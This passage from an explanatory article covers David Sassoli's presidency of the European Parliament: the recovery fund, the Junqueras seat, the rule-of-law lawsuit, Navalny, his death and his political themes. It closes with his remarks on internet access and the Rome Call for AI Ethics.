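| A say over how the fund is spent | Regular information and meetings, but no vote on national spending plans |
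| Cuts in funding for breaches of the rule of law | A regulation allowing them where a breach affects EU money |

Eunews credits Sassoli with leading these negotiations on Parliament's behalf and predicts that people will remember his fight over the rule of law in particular. But others handled the detailed bargaining. A team from the budget committee under its chair, the Belgian conservative Johan Van Overtveldt, negotiated the money, and two other MEPs, Petri Sarvamaa and Eider Gardiazabal Rubial, negotiated the rule-of-law regulation.

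Sassoli put the Parliament's case to the heads of government. The President of the Parliament speaks at the start of each European Council and then leaves. Vassallo writes that others often treated these speeches as a formality but that Sassoli prepared them carefully. In October 2020 he used one to tell the leaders that the €39 billion in dispute was small in a package of €1.8 trillion, but they gave less than half of the disputed sum. His speeches helped keep up the pressure, but the Parliament's power to refuse its consent probably mattered more.

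Von der Leyen gave a more personal account in a September 2026 speech, reported in The Brussels Times' *Von der Leyen honours Sassoli's legacy, recalling pivotal role in EU recovery* (2026). She remembered sketching figures for the recovery plan on a paper tissue while sitting with Sassoli on the Parliament's terrace. She said he had pressed for a strong European response and that the Parliament had approved the package in 57 days.

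She is the only source for the detail about the tissue. Exactly 57 days passed between the leaders' agreement on 21 July 2020 and 16 September, when MEPs voted on the law that allowed the Commission to borrow, so she probably meant this vote. It was fast, and it let national parliaments start ratifying the law sooner. But the Parliament only gave an opinion on that law. MEPs approved the seven-year budget in December and the rules for spending most of the recovery money in February 2021. Her account is fair about the Parliament's speed on one urgent step but leaves out the months when it withheld its consent in order to get more money.

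### The seat of Oriol Junqueras

Oriol Junqueras, a former vice-president of Catalonia, won a seat in the European Parliament in May 2019 while in prison awaiting judgment for his part in the 2017 independence referendum. Spain's Supreme Court did not let him leave prison to complete the formalities for taking his seat. In October it sentenced him to 13 years for sedition and misuse of public funds.

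On 19 December 2019 the Court of Justice ruled that the Catalan politician Oriol Junqueras had become an MEP, with immunity, as soon as Spain declared the election results. The court said Spain should have asked the Parliament to lift that immunity if it wanted to keep him in custody. Sassoli called on the Spanish authorities to comply with the ruling.

Spain's electoral board decided on 3 January 2020 that Junqueras's conviction disqualified him. Six days later, the Supreme Court refused to release him, holding that he could no longer claim immunity from his trial because he had already been convicted. Sassoli then announced that the seat was vacant as of 3 January. Catalan MEPs accused the Parliament of giving in. The Parliament maintained that national law governs disqualification and that it could only take note of the result.

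Junqueras sued the Parliament and lost, first in December 2020 and again on appeal two years later, because the EU judges agreed that the Parliament had no power to overrule Spain on this point. The December 2019 ruling did help two other Catalan politicians who had fled to Belgium, Carles Puigdemont and Toni Comín, and they took their seats in January 2020. Spain pardoned Junqueras in 2021 but kept his ban on holding office.

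### Taking the Commission to court

The rule-of-law regulation of 2020 led to a conflict with von der Leyen. Hungary and Poland had blocked the budget over it. To get their agreement, the European Council agreed in December 2020 that, before applying the regulation, the Commission would write guidelines and wait for the Court of Justice to rule on it. But the regulation applied from 1 January 2021, and most MEPs held that a summit statement could not suspend a law.

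In June 2021 the Parliament voted to start proceedings against the Commission for failing to act, and Sassoli sent the formal demand. The Commission replied that it was already examining possible breaches and that guidelines would help its decisions survive in court. In October Poland's constitutional court ruled that parts of the EU treaty were incompatible with the Polish constitution, and Sassoli said this could not remain without consequences. The legal affairs committee recommended suing the Commission that month. Sassoli instructed the Parliament's lawyers to prepare the case, and they filed it on 29 October.

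Sassoli's signature started the case against the Commission, but he was carrying out what MEPs had voted for. He died before it was resolved. The Court upheld the regulation in February 2022, the Commission opened a procedure against Hungary in April, and the Parliament dropped its action. In December 2022, EU governments froze about €6.3 billion intended for Hungary. The lawsuit may have hurried the Commission along, but the Commission had promised to act once the Court ruled.

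### Russia and the prize for Navalny

In March 2021 the EU imposed sanctions on six Russians, four of them over the imprisonment of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia responded on 30 April by barring eight European officials from the country, including Sassoli and Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission. The Russian foreign ministry called the EU's sanctions unlawful and an attempt to interfere in Russian affairs. Sassoli answered that threats would not silence him or the Parliament. The EU's governments, rather than the Parliament, had adopted the sanctions, so Moscow was presumably punishing him for the office he held and for what the Parliament had said about Navalny.

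That October the Parliament awarded Navalny the Sakharov Prize, its annual award for human rights. The Conference of Presidents, which included Sassoli, chose him from a shortlist. Sassoli presided over the ceremony in Strasbourg on 15 December, where Navalny's daughter Daria accepted the prize because her father was in a penal colony. Vassallo treats Sassoli's speech that day, in which he called for a new project of hope for Europe, as one of his most important. Russia did not lift the ban in the few months before Sassoli died. Navalny died in prison in February 2024.

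### The end of his term

Sassoli was already seriously ill when he gave that speech. He had entered hospital in Strasbourg in September 2021 with severe pneumonia caused by legionella bacteria. He was away from the Parliament for about two months, missed von der Leyen's annual State of the Union address, and did not chair a plenary session again until the end of November.

He at first left open the possibility of a second term, although under the 2019 agreement it was the EPP's turn. In mid-December he ruled it out, telling his group that he had worked to widen the majority behind von der Leyen and did not want to split the pro-European side. That reason makes sense on its own, because a contest with the EPP would have set the two largest groups in that majority against each other, and he would probably have lost. His health, which he did not mention, may also have influenced his decision.

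He went into hospital again in late December, at a cancer centre in Aviano in north-eastern Italy, with a serious complication caused by an immune disorder. He died there on 11 January 2022, aged 65. MEPs had planned to begin electing his successor a week later, and they chose Roberta Metsola, a Maltese EPP member who had been one of his vice-presidents.

Under Metsola, the Bureau decided on 9 February 2026 to name the Parliament's Treves building in Brussels after him. *A Bruxelles, un nuovo edificio intitolato a David Sassoli* (Cuomo, 2026) notes that he is the third Italian with a building there, after Altiero Spinelli and Alcide De Gasperi. Antonio Tajani, his predecessor as President and now Italy's foreign minister, represented the government at the ceremony on 29 September. The prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, who leads a party of the nationalist right, said that their political views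 had differed but that this had never stopped her from appreciating his seriousness, ability and loyalty (Aise, *Il Parlamento europeo intitola un edificio a David Sassoli*). His wife, the architect Alessandra Vittorini, told the guests that schools and public spaces already carried his name, and that a building of the institution he had chosen 17 years before now did too.

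## What were his main political themes, and what did he say about AI?

Sassoli laid out most of his themes on 3 July 2019, in the speech he gave just after his election (published in English by Eunews, 2024). He told MEPs that youth unemployment, migration, climate change and the digital revolution called for new ideas and the courage to combine wisdom with boldness. Claudio Sardo, a journalist and writer, later edited a collection of Sassoli's speeches as President, *La saggezza e l'audacia* ("Wisdom and boldness", 2023). According to Vassallo, it has one part on ethics and politics, one of addresses to the European institutions, and one of speeches at the opening of European Council summits.

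A President speaks for the whole Parliament, so these speeches mix his opinions with demands that MEPs had already voted for. For example, Parliament had called for new EU revenues long before he did. His suggestion of writing off pandemic debt was more his own view.

### A stronger Parliament and an end to vetoes

In *Making the European Parliament the guarantor of the independence of European citizens* (2019), a shortened version of his first speech, Sassoli said that the new term should make the Parliament "the leading player in a full European democracy". He wanted it to have the right to propose laws, as most national parliaments do. Normally only the Commission can propose EU laws, though the Parliament can ask for a proposal and then amend or reject it.

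He was blunter about national vetoes over taxation, foreign policy and the seven-year budget, saying that not even a block of flats could work if everyone had to agree. In December 2021, Eunews reported, he called unanimity anachronistic because it shapes decisions without respecting either majorities or oppositions. He had seen a veto used a year earlier, when Hungary and Poland held up the budget over the rule-of-law regulation.

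Vassallo traces this view to Sassoli's first years as an MEP. The Lisbon Treaty gave the Parliament new powers in December 2009, a few months after he arrived, but during the financial crisis the heads of government took the main decisions among themselves. Sassoli thought it dangerous for the only directly elected EU institution to come second to them.

Sassoli used the Conference on the Future of Europe, a year of citizens' panels and debates that began in May 2021, to argue for changing the treaties. He told the conference that the EU might grow to 35 states once the western Balkan countries joined, and that the existing rules could hardly work for a union of that size. This is his best argument, since every new member adds another possible veto.

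But governments keep their vetoes because other countries could otherwise outvote a small country on tax or foreign policy, and its voters could not reverse the decision at their own elections. Sassoli's comparison with a block of flats leaves out what governments most want to protect, because the owners share a roof and a budget but do not conduct foreign policy together.

Abolishing the veto is also difficult in practice because it requires unanimity. The treaties let leaders move many subjects to majority voting without a full revision, but only if all the leaders agree. On 9 May 2022, the day the Conference ended, thirteen governments, mostly in northern, central and eastern Europe, warned against a premature attempt to change the treaties.

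Sassoli did not expect new rules to be enough. Sardo quotes him as saying that politics dies without "intermediate bodies", meaning the associations, unions and parties that stand between citizens and the state. He had grown up in such groups and thought that without them, politicians would only appear to represent people.

He also wanted EU membership to carry obligations. In October 2021, after Poland's constitutional court had challenged the EU treaty, he reminded the national leaders in *Democracy, freedom and the rule of law are not up for negotiation* that Poland had helped to write the laws it was now resisting. Vassallo adds that Sassoli was prepared to deny the EU's economic benefits to member states that did not respect its values.

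### Inequality, the environment and pandemic debt

Sassoli treated inequality and environmental damage as one problem. He argued that the economy could not change course unless governments dealt with inequality first, and that environmental decline was a social question. At the opening of the July 2020 summit on the recovery fund, he told the leaders that the idea of unlimited growth was finished and that they had to decide "how and where to grow", as SIR reported. A year later, in a speech covered by EU Reporter, he linked the recovery to fairly paid work.

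Climate policy can make poor households poorer. In July 2021 the Commission proposed to extend carbon trading to heating and road fuels, which would raise their price. People on low incomes spend a larger share of their money on these fuels and are less able to buy an electric car or insulate a home. That October Sassoli told EU leaders that Europe must not choose between social justice and the green transition. But in the same speech he listed the extension of carbon trading among the new sources of revenue the EU needed.

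He relied on the Social Climate Fund to resolve the contradiction. The Commission had proposed that the fund support vulnerable households with an amount equal to about a quarter of the expected revenue from the new carbon price. Whether this would be enough depended on how high the carbon price rose and how quickly the help arrived, and he gave no figures for either.

His most controversial economic idea was that the debt governments had run up during the pandemic might be cancelled. The European Central Bank (ECB) was buying large amounts of this debt. In an interview with la Repubblica in mid-November 2020, Sassoli called cancellation an interesting working hypothesis. Avvenire's *Cancelling some of the debt in Europe is no longer a taboo* (2020) reported his remark with approval. Its author had argued a month earlier that the ECB should write off such debt to avoid burdening future generations.

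Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, rejected the idea within days, when Marco Zanni, an Italian MEP from the nationalist Identity and Democracy group, raised it at a hearing on 19 November. She said she did not even ask herself the question, because any such step would break the law. Agence Europe's *ECB has delivered and we’ll continue to deliver* noted that Sassoli had mentioned the same possibility. In a letter to another MEP, Manon Aubry, Lagarde (2021) repeated that cancellation was incompatible with the treaties.

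The treaties forbid the ECB to finance governments. It can buy their bonds from investors, but forgiving the debt would amount to giving governments the money. Riccardo Fraccaro, a Five Star Movement member of the Italian government, tried to get around this ban. According to BusinessLIVE's *Italy calls on European Central Bank to cancel Covid-19 debt* (2020), he argued that the treaty also obliges the bank to support the EU's general economic policies, as long as prices remain stable.

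Sassoli's own party did not support him on debt cancellation. Vincenzo Amendola, the PD minister for European affairs, told Bloomberg that it was impossible under the current treaties (*Italy Won’t Seek to Cancel Debt Purchased by ECB, Minister Says*), and the finance minister, Roberto Gualtieri, also opposed it.

Veronica De Romanis, an economist at Luiss University in Rome, argued on Twitter that cancelling one person's debt cancels another's credit, in this case that of the people who buy European bonds to finance the recovery. Kritica Economica reproduced her post in order to dispute it. Hers is a good argument against writing off bonds in private hands, but it is easier to answer than Lagarde's legal objection because it applies less well to bonds the ECB holds. Even then, investors might charge governments more if they came to expect write-offs.

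By December 2021 Sassoli was asking for something more achievable. He told the leaders that the future could not remain "hostage to the 3% deficit rule" and called for a realistic reform (SIR's *European Council*). The EU rule limits a government's annual borrowing to 3 per cent of national income. The EU revised its budget rules in 2024, giving governments more time to reduce their debts, but kept that limit.

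### Migration and rescue at sea

Under the EU's Dublin rules, the country where an asylum seeker first arrives usually has to deal with the claim. Italy and Greece have long complained about this. In the previous term, the Parliament had backed a reform that would distribute asylum seekers among all member states, but the governments never agreed on a position. In his first speech as President, Sassoli told the governments that it was time to discuss the reform, and that they were unprepared for every emergency and blamed each other.

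He also said defending the life of anyone in danger was a duty under the treaties and international conventions. He was probably referring to rescue at sea. Four days earlier, the captain of the rescue ship Sea-Watch 3 had docked at Lampedusa with migrants on board, defying Matteo Salvini, who as interior minister had closed Italian ports to such ships.

Salvini and others argued that rescue ships encourage people to attempt the crossing and so help the smugglers. This argument does not refute Sassoli's point about the law, because a captain must help people in distress whatever brought them there. But the duty to rescue does not determine where the survivors should live, which is what the governments were arguing about.

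Sassoli proposed humanitarian corridors to reduce the number of dangerous crossings. These would let people entitled to protection travel to Europe legally without paying traffickers, and governments would take part voluntarily. CDE Almería's *European Parliament President David Sassoli’s speech to the European Council* also records his warning, in connection with Turkey, that nobody should use people in need as a bargaining chip.

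In 2021 the Belarusian regime helped migrants reach its borders with Poland, Lithuania and Latvia to pressure the EU. On 7 October twelve interior ministers asked the Commission to help pay for border barriers. Two weeks later Sassoli told EU leaders that considering a wall against people whom others were using as a "hybrid weapon" was not a sign of strength. He said strength meant managing migration together in a controlled and orderly way.

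Sassoli argued that the EU's inability to agree on migration made it easy to blackmail. He accepted that Belarus was exploiting the migrants, and he was not calling for open borders. Border governments could reply that a common policy would take years, while they had to deal with people arriving that week. The EU adopted a new migration pact in 2024. It obliges all member states to contribute but lets them pay or send other help instead of taking in asylum seekers, so it is less demanding than the Parliament's earlier reform.

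In his last Christmas message, quoted by Jahier (2022), Sassoli said that people embody hope "when we do not put up walls at our borders".

### Antifascism

Sassoli believed that the Italian republic and the European Union had both grown out of the fight against fascism. In July 2019 he explained this through his family. His father had fought other Europeans at 20, and his mother, at about the same age, had left her home and taken refuge with other families. He said that many MEPs could tell similar stories and none of them would call the Union an accident of history.

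In the same speech, Sassoli named the British soldiers who died in Normandy, the fighters of the Warsaw Ghetto, and Hans and Sophie Scholl. The Scholls belonged to the White Rose, the German student resistance group after which Sassoli's friends had named their association. He also said that obedience could not be considered a virtue when conscience forbade it, echoing Lorenzo Milani, a Florentine priest who defended conscientious objectors in the 1960s. In 2021 he invited Ursula von der Leyen to the former concentration camp of Fossoli, in northern Italy. She recalled the visit and quoted his words about the Scholls at his memorial ceremony (*Speech by President von der Leyen*).

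Sassoli drew a practical lesson from this history, that European institutions were the "antidote" to nationalism. He distinguished love of one's country, which he shared, from nationalism, an ideology he thought led people to feel superior and then to fight. This view helps explain why he was so reluctant to let nationalist parties into parliamentary posts.

He often referred to the Ventotene Manifesto, a plan for a European federation that Altiero Spinelli and Ernesto Rossi wrote in 1941 while the fascist regime held them on an island. Giorgia Meloni attacked it in the Italian parliament in March 2025, when she read out passages on revolution and private property and said this was not her Europe. The passages are real, and they show that Spinelli and Rossi were less committed to parliamentary democracy in the short term than many of the manifesto's admirers suggest. But Sassoli used Ventotene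 as a symbol of cooperation after war, and he paired it with the much more cautious Schuman Declaration of 1950, which led to the pooling of coal and steel.

Central and eastern Europeans had a stronger reason to doubt his account. For many of them, the defeat of Nazism in 1945 led to four decades of communist rule under regimes that called themselves antifascist. On 19 September 2019 MEPs adopted a resolution on European remembrance by 535 votes to 66, with 52 abstentions. It condemned Nazi and communist crimes together and held that the 1939 pact between Hitler and Stalin had paved the way for the war. Critics, many of them on the Italian left, objected that it equated the Soviet Union, which had done much to defeat Hitler, with Nazi Germany.

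Sassoli's emphasis differed from the resolution's. In July he had acknowledged communist repression by mentioning the tanks that crushed uprisings in eastern Europe. But he saw nationalism as the problem the EU existed to solve, and he drew his idea of antifascism from Italy's 1948 constitution, which communists had helped to write. That idea made sense in Italy but was less convincing as a founding story for countries that joined the EU after escaping Soviet control.

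### Press freedom and the Caruana Galizia prize

In July 2019, Sassoli said that one of the things that made Europe different was that nobody there could silence opponents. He had spent much of his career at RAI arguing about political pressure on the news, and as President he oversaw the creation of a European prize for journalists.

Daphne Caruana Galizia reported on corruption in Malta until a car bomb killed her on 16 October 2017. MEPs called for a prize in her name the following month. The Bureau, which Sassoli chaired, established it in December 2019, and the Parliament launched it on the third anniversary of her death. An independent jury chooses the winner, who receives €20,000. In October 2021 the first award went to the Pegasus Project, an international group of journalists who had investigated how governments used Israeli spyware against reporters, activists and politicians.

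The prize was established during Sassoli's presidency, but the idea was not his. It did little about the legal threats journalists face. Caruana Galizia was fighting more than forty libel suits when she died. The EU adopted a directive against abusive lawsuits of this kind in 2024, two years after Sassoli's death.

### Digital technology and AI

On digital policy, Sassoli spoke most about internet access. In July 2020 he wrote an open letter in la Repubblica to Romano Prodi, a former president of the Commission, arguing that internet access should be a human right. The lockdowns had shown that people without a connection were shut out of work and social life (Agence Europe's *Internet access must become new human right, says David Sassoli* (2020)). At a debate that October, covered by Eunews (2020), he said that those who want to restrict democracy begin by limiting access to the internet.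 He also commissioned a report on democratic digitalisation from Simona Levi, founder of the activist group Xnet. Xnet's *The legacy of David Sassoli* quotes him as saying that Europe should invest in its own alternatives for strategic infrastructure.

He wanted elected lawmakers to set the rules for large platforms. In December 2021, the day after MEPs adopted their position on the Digital Markets Act, he told EU leaders that the web giants must not "supplant the people as law-makers".

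His best-known appearance on AI was in Rome on 28 February 2020, at the signing of the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican institute, had promoted this declaration of six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Sassoli gave an address, but no full text seems to be publicly available. In an interview that day, printed by Quotidiano di Ragusa, he said that AI cut off from values could intrude on people's lives and on states. He asked for a legal model of protection, if possible a common one, but made no specific demand of companies. He expected the Commission's new white paper on AI to open a public discussion.

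The Rome Call for AI Ethics website also attributes to him a statement warning that AI could concentrate enormous power at the expense of the most vulnerable. But it attributes the same words to Paolo Benanti, the initiative's scientific director, so it is unclear who wrote them.

Sassoli probably did not sign the Call. Quotidiano di Ragusa counted him among the signatories, as did Kahn (2020) in *In A.I., what would Jesus do?*, but both published on the day of the event and may have assumed that every speaker signed. *The First Signatories*, by Rome Call for AI Ethics, lists five other people and mentions him only as a speaker. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, the Academy's president, named the same five and recalled Sassoli's "presence and applause" (Omnes). Kahn also expected critics to find the principles vague and hard to enforce, an objection that Sassoli's request for legislation partly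 addressed.

In October 2020 MEPs voted on recommendations for regulating platforms and high-risk technologies, including AI, but these were Parliament's positions rather than Sassoli's own. On 21 April 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act, he was addressing the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly about the decline of freedom and democracy (Eunews, *Stato di diritto, Sassoli*, 2021). Any comment he made on the Act itself attracted little attention. The Act became law in 2024, and The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission had, since 2 August, had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers.
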